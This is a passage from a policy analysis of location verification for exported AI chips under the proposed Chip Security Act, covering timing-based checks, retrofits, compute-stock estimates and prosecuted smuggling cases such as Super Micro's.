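Published measurements made over the internet are encouraging. The unsigned explainer cites a 2022 study that used 80 landmarks to locate computers in Europe with a median error below 100 km, and a 2024 study that used 450 landmarks in the United States and was similarly precise. But half of the errors were larger than the median, and IAPS notes that most academic work in this field doesn't consider owners who try to deceive the system.

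Whether a typical error of 100 km is acceptable depends on the border. By IAPS's approximate distances, Seoul is 600 km from the Chinese port of Qingdao, so even an imprecise reading could tell them apart. Singapore and Kuala Lumpur are 300 km apart. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia, so a reading with that error would not show which side of the border a chip was on. The explainer suggests putting extra landmarks near such borders, including the one between Taiwan and China.

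### A 5G radio inside the chip package

Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, tried to reduce the variation by avoiding the server's software and network card. Their design puts a 5G radio in the same package as the AI chip, so the chip answers directly to a base station on the site. They simulated this with settings meant for industrial uses such as remote surgery, where delays must be short and regular, and compared it with the ordinary 5G that most public networks run. For each version, they simulated 20 cells and ran 1,000 checks in each.

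| Result in the simulation | Ordinary 5G | Low-delay 5G |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest honest reply (Tmin) | 17.11 ms | 3.11 ms |
| Median honest reply | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
| Pass mark that 99.9 percent of honest replies meet (T) | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Spread (T − Tmin, before rounding) | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Extra distance that could go unnoticed, by the formula | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Extra distance at which every check failed | 2,000 km | 300 km |

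With the speed in fibre at 200 km per millisecond, the low-delay result is 200 × 2.60 / 2, or 260 km.

Ordinary 5G works poorly for location checks because devices can send data only at set times. In the simulation, a device could send only once every 10 ms, so a reply that was ready early had to wait. That wait could absorb almost all of the extra travel time. Adding 750 km of fibre should lengthen the round trip by 7.5 ms, but it raised the median by less than 1 ms. The low-delay version of 5G let the chip reply every 1.25 ms, and the extra distance showed clearly in the timing.

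The 260 km figure is an estimate, not a sharp boundary. The low-delay system rejected 27 percent of replies with 150 km of extra fibre and 99 percent with 250 km. It also rejected about one honest reply in a thousand, because Rajaraman and colleagues set the pass mark to allow that rate. At that rate, checking a million chips once a day would produce about a thousand false rejections daily.

Repeated checks solve most of this problem, allowing a verifier to detect much smaller distances than the formula suggests. The design flags a chip only after nine failures in its last 1,000 checks. An honest chip would fail that often in about one in a million runs of 1,000 checks, if its failures were independent. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied the rule to their simulated replies, it flagged none of the 20 honest chips and all 20 chips with 100 km of extra fibre. Half of the chips with extra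 fibre took more than 374 checks to flag, or about 16 days at one check an hour.

These results come from a simulation, not a real radio. It had one chip per cell, 300 metres from the base station, with a clear line of sight and no other traffic, whereas a large data centre would have thousands of chips sharing the equipment. The results also depend heavily on the network operator's settings. Lengthening the time slots from 0.25 ms to 1 ms raised the hidden distance from 260 to 973 km. The simulation also left out part of the design, a check against the phone company's own records of which base station a chip is using.

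The design would need a new chip package with the radio, a security processor and a circuit that can stop the chip from computing. Every approved site would need a private 5G cell run by a licensed operator. Each time a chip passed a check, it would get permission to keep working for a limited time, and it would halt if that permission expired before it passed another. The design therefore goes well beyond what the Chip Security Act would require, and it could not help with chips already abroad.

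### The H100 prototype and Nvidia's fleet software

Work on existing Nvidia chips uses software and the ordinary internet. Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have already prototyped a "rudimentary" timing check on the H100, but they give no accuracy figures or test conditions. The prototype still shows that the H100, which Nvidia began selling years before any location rule, can sign and return a timed message. It does not show that the check would work across thousands of chips, or with an owner who wanted it to fail.

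Nvidia has developed its own location check. According to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025), by December 2025 the company had been demonstrating it privately for some months but had not released it. The feature would be an optional software update that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. It uses the chips' confidential computing features, which protect data during processing and can also prove a chip's identity and software state.

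The location feature is part of a product that Newsroom America calls Fleet Intelligence, which lets data centre operators monitor their chips. The customer installs a small program that collects data from the chips and times their communication with Nvidia's servers. The Decoder, an AI news site, described its accuracy as comparable to that of other internet-based location services. That would normally be enough to identify a country, though not always near a border. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, Nvidia planned to start with its Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation and security controls than the older Hopper (the H100 and its relatives) and Ampere generations. How much an older chip could do depends on the security features built into it.

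Nvidia publicly presented the software as a way to monitor "health, integrity and inventory". It confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. As an optional product, it could do little directly about smuggling because, as Rajaraman and colleagues note, the operator can disable or remove it. An honest cloud company might install it to keep track of its property or to reassure Nvidia and BIS. A smuggler would not install it, but many honest customers won't either, so its absence doesn't prove that chips were smuggled. If the Commerce Department made such a program a condition of export, a missing reply would become suspicious, and the software would be much more useful.

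Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips and others across its data centres for security reasons, according to two people with direct knowledge of its operations cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Google did not comment. A company that tracks its own equipment controls the building, the network and the software, so its task is far easier than that of an American regulator trying to locate a server in somebody else's data centre in Malaysia.

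### What it would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald put firmware development alone at under $1 million, and a network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They cite the same IAPS study for these higher figures, so the gap probably reflects a larger network rather than new evidence about prices.

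Even $12.5 million is only about half of one percent of what Nvidia earned from licensed sales of H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. The verifier could also rent landmark servers from cloud companies instead of building them.

The estimates cover engineering and servers but not the people who would follow up failed checks. They would have to ask the owner what happened, look at the records and perhaps send an inspector, even though firewalls and network faults will probably cause most of the early failures. The ten employees in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate could not investigate every chip worldwide that stops responding without explanation, so the companies would have to sort through most of the cases.

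### CSET's assessment

The September 2026 CSET report is more cautious than earlier think-tank proposals. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen judged each way of locating a chip by its verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and concluded that pings and physical inspections were the most feasible. They considered pings more robust than other remote location methods, and more robust than inventory software, video inspections or having owners post chips to an inspector. They also judged pings cheaper and easier to scale than physical inspections.

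CSET therefore recommends one central ping system, with inspectors to investigate the leads it produces. But companies would first have a trial period in which they chose their own form of location verification, so that industry could develop and test different approaches. BIS would then decide whether to make one or more of them mandatory. This fits the June wording of the Act fairly well.

CSET warns that shortcomings limit both the effectiveness and the net value of location checks, a stronger reservation than any from Avellar and Grunewald. They acknowledge that determined owners could defeat a timing check, but still rate its effectiveness as "high" and describe it as not invasive. The difference seems to come partly from their standards. Avellar and Grunewald consider a check worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive. CSET agrees that it would, but wants policymakers to weigh the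 remaining gaps against the cost.

A timing system's results are only as trustworthy as its landmarks, so whoever runs the landmarks must keep them secure. The signature proves a chip's identity only while its key stays secret, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that somebody with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. This idea is promising but not yet a replacement for keys. In small-scale tests, their method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but a few chips in a laboratory are much easier to tell apart than hundreds of thousands of the same model.

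IAPS thinks timing checks would deter most potential smugglers but expects that technically advanced opponents, including states, could still manipulate them. If so, a passed check is strong evidence of a chip's location when a small reseller holds it, but weaker evidence when the holder is an organisation with a government's resources.

CSET recommends that BIS certify an independent third party to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia's software instead reports to Nvidia, which earns money from selling chips and would be checking its own customers.

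### Whether it is feasible

On 3 March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) objected to "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms. SIA (2026) also warned that rushing to legislate complex, costly and unproven security features could undermine global trust in American chips.

The statement predates the committee's revised bill and is less persuasive against the June wording, which also accepts audits and company statements. It still has some force against pings, because a prototype and a private demonstration do not amount to a test across many countries and networks, and the published work does not yet show how often an ordinary data centre would fail a check through no fault of its own.

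However, Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia privately told him it could implement chip tracking, according to an account MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to comment or confirm what Foster had said, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The magazine noted that the private acknowledgement went further than anything the company had said in public.

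Foster's account rests only on his memory of private conversations, and he wants the Act to pass. It is also unclear which measures Nvidia's representatives had in mind. His account is still believable because Nvidia had privately shown others a working location feature by the end of 2025. An engineer who said that Nvidia can make its chips answer a timed message and an industry association that doubted a worldwide mandate would work could both have been sincere.

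Nvidia may have a commercial reason for saying little in public. Under export law, a seller's responsibility for later diversion depends on what it knew. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang admitted that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In his prepared statement, he denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). A location system would make that denial harder, because a customer whose servers never came online would be an obvious warning sign. Nvidia has not given this as a reason, and Foster told MIT Technology Review that he didn't ask why the company had not adopted such tools voluntarily.

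In June 2026, six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Act, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, which summarised an NBC News report. They argued that better verification would make American chip companies more competitive. The six companies would presumably also sell more of their own services under the Act, so their letter is better evidence of commercial interest than of whether the technology works.

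Foster wants to go further and, according to Newsroom America, plans a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip. The licence would be checked before the chip could connect. This would control the chip's use, and the objections about security and trust would apply much more strongly.

### Security, privacy and trust

Any feature that lets a chip communicate with an outside party gives attackers another place to look for flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location requirement could make the chips less secure and compromise the systems they power, in the United States and allied countries. The concern is reasonable, particularly if every exported chip ran the same flawed firmware.

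The risk depends on what the software can do. A program that only signs a random number and returns it needs no access to a customer's data or models and no ability to change how the chip works. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest a limited interface between the security hardware and the rest of the chip. Independent researchers could examine such a small program before anyone had to install it. But software rushed to meet a deadline could still contain mistakes, and a recall would be difficult once the servers were spread across dozens of countries.

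Nvidia has objected most strongly to kill switches. In August 2025, it said there was "no such thing as a ‘good’ secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). That objection doesn't apply to a timing check, which is neither secret nor a way into the chip. The same article reports a more relevant worry among some technology policy experts, that a location requirement could lead to more intrusive controls later. Foster's plan for operating licences and the 5G design's halting circuit suggest that this worry is realistic.

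Opponents often compare the Act with the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The Center for AI Safety rejects the comparison because a location check doesn't decrypt anything.

On privacy, the Center for AI Safety says that companies would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The June wording does not guarantee this arrangement, because the Secretary could still build a chip registry. A foreign company worried about American officials knowing where its servers are would want the regulations to settle the matter.

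Location data on thousands of servers could be sensitive even without data on what they were running, because it could show where a company was building capacity and how quickly. The timing method is imprecise, which limits this exposure somewhat. A regulator that needs to rule out China does not need a street address from the ping, although a chip registry would contain one.

The remaining objection is about reputation, and better engineering would not entirely remove it. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a government mandate would make American control over the technology appear to be growing. Foreign customers might then buy elsewhere even if the check were harmless. IAPS expects the opposite effect on trade, because a government that can check where chips are has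 less need to ban or license exports to whole countries. A buyer in Malaysia, which has faced new licence requirements since 19 November 2026, might accept a small signed program in exchange for easier access to chips. But the Act would add a check without removing any licence requirement.

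## Adding location checks to chips sold before a rule

A manufacturer can add a location check to some AI chips after selling them, because the check is mostly software and recent Nvidia chips already have the hardware it needs. But the check works only if the owner installs the software. A company that lawfully bought its servers before the rule and has left them in place will often have no duty to install it.

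### What a retrofit needs

Every chip needs an identity key to sign its replies. Software alone cannot safely add one later, because an owner could copy a key from ordinary memory to another machine. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the key is already in its processors. The Center for AI Safety makes the same argument, citing the attestation features that cloud companies already use.

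The chip also needs software that can respond to a landmark server. AI Frontiers reported that the communication hardware is already on the chips, so Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that the update could take as little as six months. Some critics say that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, but that timeline applies to new hardware.

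Some data centres are air-gapped, meaning they are cut off from outside networks for security. A chip there cannot answer a ping, whatever software it runs. The Center for AI Safety points to on-site audits as the alternative.

A location check also requires a record of where the chip should be, and the manufacturer's records may stop at the first buyer. A retrofit can help, because an owner who enrols a server can declare its address at the same time. If the distributor's invoice names a company other than the one enrolling the server, the manufacturer has a reason to ask what happened.

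Finally, the owner has to agree. Unlike the key and the software, the owner's agreement, the network connection and the record don't depend on the chip's generation.

| Nvidia generation | Identity key | Software for a location check |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100, A800) | Weaker security features than later chips; doubtful for this purpose | No known demonstration |
| Hopper (H100, H800, H20, H200) | Usable on the H100 | Rudimentary prototype on the H100 |
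| Blackwell (including the B300) | Usable, with stronger attestation | Nvidia's optional software, planned for this generation first |

An update written for the H100 would probably work on the other Hopper chips, which share its basic design. The A100 is harder because Nvidia's location software relies on confidential computing, which the company introduced later, with Hopper. An A100 might need a different and less secure method, or a visit from an inspector.

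Other companies' chips would need their own updates. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest.

### Adding hardware to an old server

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected remote location checks to need more than a software update. They thought the checks would require either newly manufactured chips or a second processor installed beside each existing one. But they were planning for a treaty between governments, which are far better able to fake a chip's location than resellers are. A software update could therefore be worthwhile for export enforcement but inadequate for a treaty.

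The second processor would sit with the AI chip inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But a technician would have to open every server, and an owner who would not install an update is even less likely to allow that. The Chip Security Act also does not direct the Commerce Department to require physical changes to hardware.

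Some published timelines are much longer than six months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, then another four years before enough chips have them. But that estimate is for features far harder to build than a timed reply, such as tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's calculations.

### Willing and unwilling owners

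A Malaysian cloud company that bought 5,000 H100s in 2024 and still has them all can enrol them easily. It can test the update on one rack, install it on the others during routine maintenance and give Nvidia the address. This might take its staff a few days. The company gets an independent record that its chips are where it says they are, which could help with its next licence application.

Suppose another company in the same city bought 5,000 chips and secretly sent 2,000 of them to Shenzhen. If it enrols only the remaining 3,000, the missing 2,000 will be obvious. If it also installs the software in Shenzhen, those chips will reply too slowly to be in Malaysia. Its best option is to decline to enrol any chips and give a reason that plenty of honest companies would also give, such as the risk of an outage or a promise to customers that no outside party will have access to the servers.

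A refusal is stronger evidence of diversion when more honest owners accept the update. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 owners, 20 have diverted chips and refuse the update. If half of the 980 honest owners also refuse, only 4 percent of the 510 refusals come from diverters. If 95 percent of the honest owners accept, there are 69 refusals, and 29 percent come from diverters. BIS could investigate 69 companies, though probably not 510. A voluntary programme could therefore still help find smugglers, but only if nearly all honest owners joined.

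Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of the CSET report, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that CSET had simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of pings and physical inspections. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This is a good argument for pings on new chips, which can arrive with the software installed. If the owner of an older chip refuses the software, a physical inspection may be the only option left, and the owner can refuse that too.

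### What could change an owner's mind

#### Later software

Nvidia could include the location check in every new version of its firmware and drivers. Owners who wanted security fixes or support for new AI models would then have to accept the check. Commercial cloud companies would probably accept it, because their customers expect current software.

A software update that adds location checks is weaker against an owner with something to hide, because a chip keeps working when its software is out of date. IAPS discussed future mechanisms that would let a regulator lock or slow down a chip remotely, but a chip sold in 2024 can keep running without anyone's permission. A smuggler could also get new software from a friendly company, unless Nvidia activated each copy separately. If honest owners came to distrust the updates, some would stop installing them and leave known security flaws unpatched.

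#### Repairs and warranties

A manufacturer could refuse to repair a server that its owner has not enrolled. Even without such a policy, the manufacturer learns a serial number and an address from a repair request. If the manufacturer sends a replacement from another country after the rule takes effect, the replacement is a new export and needs its own location verification mechanism.

However, a three-year warranty on a server bought in 2024 would expire in 2027, quite possibly before the Commerce Department had finished its rule. A manufacturer that added a new condition to a warranty it had already sold might also breach the contract. Owners of diverted chips would avoid the official repair service anyway, since asking for help would reveal where the chips were.

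There is little public evidence on how many owners depend on the manufacturer for software or repairs, so any claim that withdrawing this support would force owners to comply is mostly guesswork.

#### Future purchases

There is better evidence for using access to future chips as an incentive to add location checks to old ones. The computing power of AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a cloud company must add 1.5 times its existing computing power in the next year to keep its market share, so losing access to new chips would hurt it far more than losing a warranty on old ones.

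Nvidia already refuses some sales. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chips & compute*, a news digest that cites Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, had testified about blocking several sales by the server builder Super Micro over concerns about who would use the chips. Teter also mentioned a block on sales to Megaspeed in October 2025. Nvidia could also refuse to supply a company that would not enrol its older chips. But Nvidia would lose revenue, and the customer might still buy from a reseller. Refusing sales would also give Nvidia little leverage over a shell company set up for a single shipment, because that company has no future purchases to lose.

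#### Licence terms

BIS could also use licences to require buyers to enrol their existing chips in location checks before buying more. It already attaches conditions at least as unusual to some licences. For instance, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, an exporter of H200s to China must show that the sale will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers. The licence requirements that BIS introduced in November 2026 for Malaysia and four other countries give it a natural opportunity to add the enrolment condition.

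This would reach growing companies in those five countries, unless an American parent company exempts them. It would not reach an owner that wants no more chips, because that owner will never apply for a licence.

### How much computing power is outside the United States

*AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries.

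The estimate comes from customs records. Companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so trade data can show where most of them go next (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). 何 also reports that China's share is about 18 percent when Epoch AI counts chips instead of computing power, because China relies more on weaker chips. Other countries with older equipment may also have a larger share of chips than of computing power, and so more servers to update than their share of computing power suggests.

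Turning these shares into quantities requires a world total. Researchers usually express it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. Stanford HAI put the total at 17.1 million, and Josh You of Epoch AI put it at around 20 million in May 2026 (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*).

| Location | Share of computing power | If the world total is 17.1 million | If it is 20 million |
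|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 12.3 million | 14.4 million |
| China | About 10% | 1.7 million | 2.0 million |
| All other countries | About 18% | 3.1 million | 3.6 million |

These figures are already out of date. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If it kept growing at that rate after May, the world total in December would be about 35 million H100-equivalents. Roughly 10 million of those would be outside the United States, including a little over 6 million outside both the United States and China.

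Customs records show where a shipment arrived but not where it went afterwards. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Some computing power that appears to be in Malaysia may therefore be in China.

The world totals also have gaps. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers the largest designers but not every manufacturer, and its data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the others. It counts chips at delivery, which can be some time before anyone switches them on.

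A different method gives a smaller share for the rest of the world. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, searched public sources for individual systems and found 75 percent of their computing power in the United States, 15 percent in China and about 10 percent elsewhere. But their dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. It also left out systems that had less than 1 percent of the leading system's performance at the time they started up, which probably excluded many smaller installations in countries without giant data centres. The Federal Reserve (2026) also treats counts of verified Chinese systems as lower bounds. The customs method seems better for this purpose, though the true share outside the United States and China could easily be several percentage points higher or lower.

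Some owners of these foreign chips would probably cooperate. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Because these companies also run data centres abroad, their share does not correspond to the 72 percent located in the United States. The published figures do not show how much of the foreign stock they own.

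Finding the other owners would take work. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its site-by-site database covered only an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing power in September 2026, at 86 sites.

### What a year of delay does

Older chips matter less each year because the industry sells so many new ones. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

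When sales grow by a constant factor *g* each year for long enough, and nobody retires any chips, the total sold to date grows by the same factor. Chips sold before a rule then make up this share of the world's computing power *t* years after it takes effect:

share = 1 / gᵗ

With *g* at 2.5, the share is 40 percent (1/2.5) after one year, 16 percent after two, and 6 percent after three.

By the same calculation, if the government announces a rule today and it takes effect in a year, 60 percent of the stock on the rule's first day will be chips that reached buyers during the wait. That share would be 37 percent with a six-month wait and 84 percent with a two-year wait.

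The June version of the Chip Security Act allows up to a year for the final rule. If there are now about 10 million H100-equivalents outside the United States, a year of growth at this rate would add 15 million before exporters had to fit any mechanism. The increase would be somewhat smaller if the American share of new chips stayed at the 78 percent reported for the first half of 2026.

Growth might slow. Epoch AI says it was about sixfold in 2023 and that there are signs of a further slowdown since 2024. The signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July. The table shows how much a slowdown would matter if it began on the day the rule took effect.

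| Time after the rule | Sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | Growth slows to 2-fold a year | Sales stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 40% | 43% | 52% |
| Two years | 16% | 20% | 35% |
| Three years | 6% | 10% | 27% |

*Share of world computing power from chips sold before the rule, if nobody retires any chips.*

Even if sales stopped growing, the older chips would fall to about half of the world's computing power within a year. The conclusion is therefore fairly reliable for the first year and less so for the third. If anything, the total stock has recently grown faster than the calculation assumes. You's May article estimates that it tripled in 2025.

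Chip generations have replaced one another quickly before. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, Nvidia's V100 provided more than 90 percent of installed performance between 2019 and 2021. The A100 had become the most common chip by 2023, and by July 2024 the H100 provided more than half of the total.

These numbers are a reason for a government to start with a simple check now rather than wait for a better one. Under the June wording, stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until the end of 2030. If the world's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year for four years, today's chips would make up less than 3 percent of it, but nearly all the rest would have gone on sale before the stronger requirement. That growth rate may not last four years. Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to be the main constraint, since on current trends the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need as much power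 as nine nuclear reactors produce.

Older chips also keep their computing power as their share falls. In March 2025 the world's leading AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, mostly H100s. The 6 million H100-equivalents that may now be outside both the United States and China could match the computing power of about 30 such machines. They will still be able to in 2029, when they may be a very small part of the world total. A regulator who worries about the largest training runs can give these chips less attention each year, but not one who worries about a task that needs only a few thousand H100s.

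### Countries without new chips, and chips that wear out

World figures can be misleading about a particular country. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s when a rule takes effect and gets no new AI chips after that. Three years later, those chips make up a smaller share of the world's computing power because other countries have bought new chips with location checks, but they still provide all of that country's computing power.

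China is partly in this position. It gets some new chips through licensed imports, smuggling and domestic production, but far fewer than American companies do. A country under a stricter embargo would be closer to the example. Older chips therefore stay important longest where the United States has most reason to look for them and where owners are least likely to install an American update.

Wear and failure would eventually reduce such a country's stock. If 5 percent of its 100,000 chips failed permanently each year, about 86,000 would be left after three years, and at 10 percent about 73,000 would be left. These rates are illustrative, because there is little public data on permanent failures across large fleets. A country that could not buy replacements would also try harder to repair broken chips or use them for parts.

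Worldwide, retiring chips makes little difference. At 2.5-fold annual growth, chips more than five years old account for only about 1 percent of all the computing power ever sold, so scrapping them all would hardly change the total. If owners instead retired 10 percent of their chips each year, regardless of age, the share of computing power sold before the rule would be 36 percent after one year and 5 percent after three, compared with 40 and 6 percent without retirement.

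Owners usually keep chips for several years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long-term contracts, so chips remain in its fleet for multiple years while it adds newer ones. Electricity use does give companies a reason to replace chips that still work. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of AI supercomputers per watt improved 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, a new system does about 2.4 times as much work per unit of electricity as a three-year-old one, and 4.3 times as much as a five-year-old one. A data centre with a fixed power supply can therefore gain a lot by replacing its servers. An owner who cannot buy new chips will tend to run the old ones until they fail.

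A chip that is obsolete for a large cloud company may still be valuable to somebody else. Selling it can bring it under the Chip Security Act for the first time, but the sale may also be when authorities lose track of it, since a batch of five-year-old servers attracts less attention than a shipment of new ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes adding geolocation to chips through firmware upgrades and having governments verify that owners have decommissioned obsolete chips. To verify that, someone would have to see the hardware destroyed, or at least record its serial numbers before it left the building.

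## The Super Micro case and physical checks on exported chips

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, with conspiring to divert servers to China. The case is a useful test for location verification because people checked for the servers in person. Super Micro audited its customer's warehouse in August 2025, and the Commerce Department arranged an inspection that December. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators had prepared for both.

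### The allegations

The U.S. Department of Justice announced the March indictment in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The defendants were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Each was charged with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The export control charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

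According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repackaged them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment.

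The only figure in the March announcement for servers that reached China is at least $510 million, covering a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often give the value of the diverted servers as $2.5 billion, but the announcement gives that figure for everything Company-1 bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, and they put holds on shipments and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and that false leases made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space. They also allege that the conspirators set out non-working replicas for the inspectors after the real servers had gone to China. The Justice Department did not say in March whether the replicas had fooled the Commerce Department's inspectors.

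The case grew on 8 December 2026, when the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman. Prosecutors say he financed servers for the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and its customers, and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed as a customer in February 2025. But prosecutors allege that Liaw later asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026).

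### What prosecutors have proved so far

Only Sun has admitted guilt. He pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His plea is strong evidence that some scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or did.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). His trial had moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026), but the December charges could delay it again. Chang and Shao are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals", or Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful (The Straits Times, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based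 Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology*, 2026).

None of the evidence that prosecutors have made public came from the chips. Most of it is typical of a fraud case. Prosecutors cite orders, false business records, payments through New York banks, encrypted messages between the defendants and footage from a warehouse's surveillance cameras. Company-1 began buying in 2024, so the charges came between 15 months and a little over two years after its first purchase.

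### When a location check would have raised an alarm

Suppose every server had carried software for ping-based checks, and Company-1 had been required to bring each one online at a declared address within 90 days of delivery. The servers that went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 would have become overdue between about late July and mid-August. By then it would have been too late to recover them.

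It could still have prevented later shipments. Company-1 had been buying since 2024, so its first servers would have been overdue well before the spring of 2025, and Super Micro or BIS could then have stopped the next order. If Company-1's $2.5 billion of purchases had been spread evenly over two years, they would have come to about $100 million a month, and about $300 million of servers could have been lost before the first 90-day deadline was missed. The actual loss might have been smaller, since the orders grew over time.

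The replicas would not have defeated this check, because a replica has no working chip to sign a reply. But a real server in a crate can't reply either, and Company-1 could have explained the missing reply by claiming that its data centre wasn't ready. Someone would also have had to act on the missing reply. If two insiders could get a compliance hold lifted, as prosecutors allege, they might have explained away an overdue server too. This is a good argument for CSET's proposal that an independent body run the checks, provided it reports to BIS as well as to the seller.

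### Earthmade Computer and the hidden trackers

On 1 October 2026 federal authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business. They accuse him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Rajaraman and colleagues write that the servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user paperwork. The case is at a much earlier stage than Sun's.

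A location check would have covered only some of this hardware. The servers allegedly held A100s, H100s and two models of gaming card, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090. The June version of the Chip Security Act excludes gaming cards, and it is doubtful whether the A100 could run Nvidia's location software. The H100s would have triggered an alarm when they failed to come online at the declared address. The $300 million covers all four models, so it is unclear how much of the alleged smuggling the check would have caught.

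Faster detection would have mattered more in an earlier case. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, allegedly from October 2022 to July 2025. Rajaraman and colleagues note that in both this case and Earthmade's, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. Even a slow location check might have shortened the alleged scheme.

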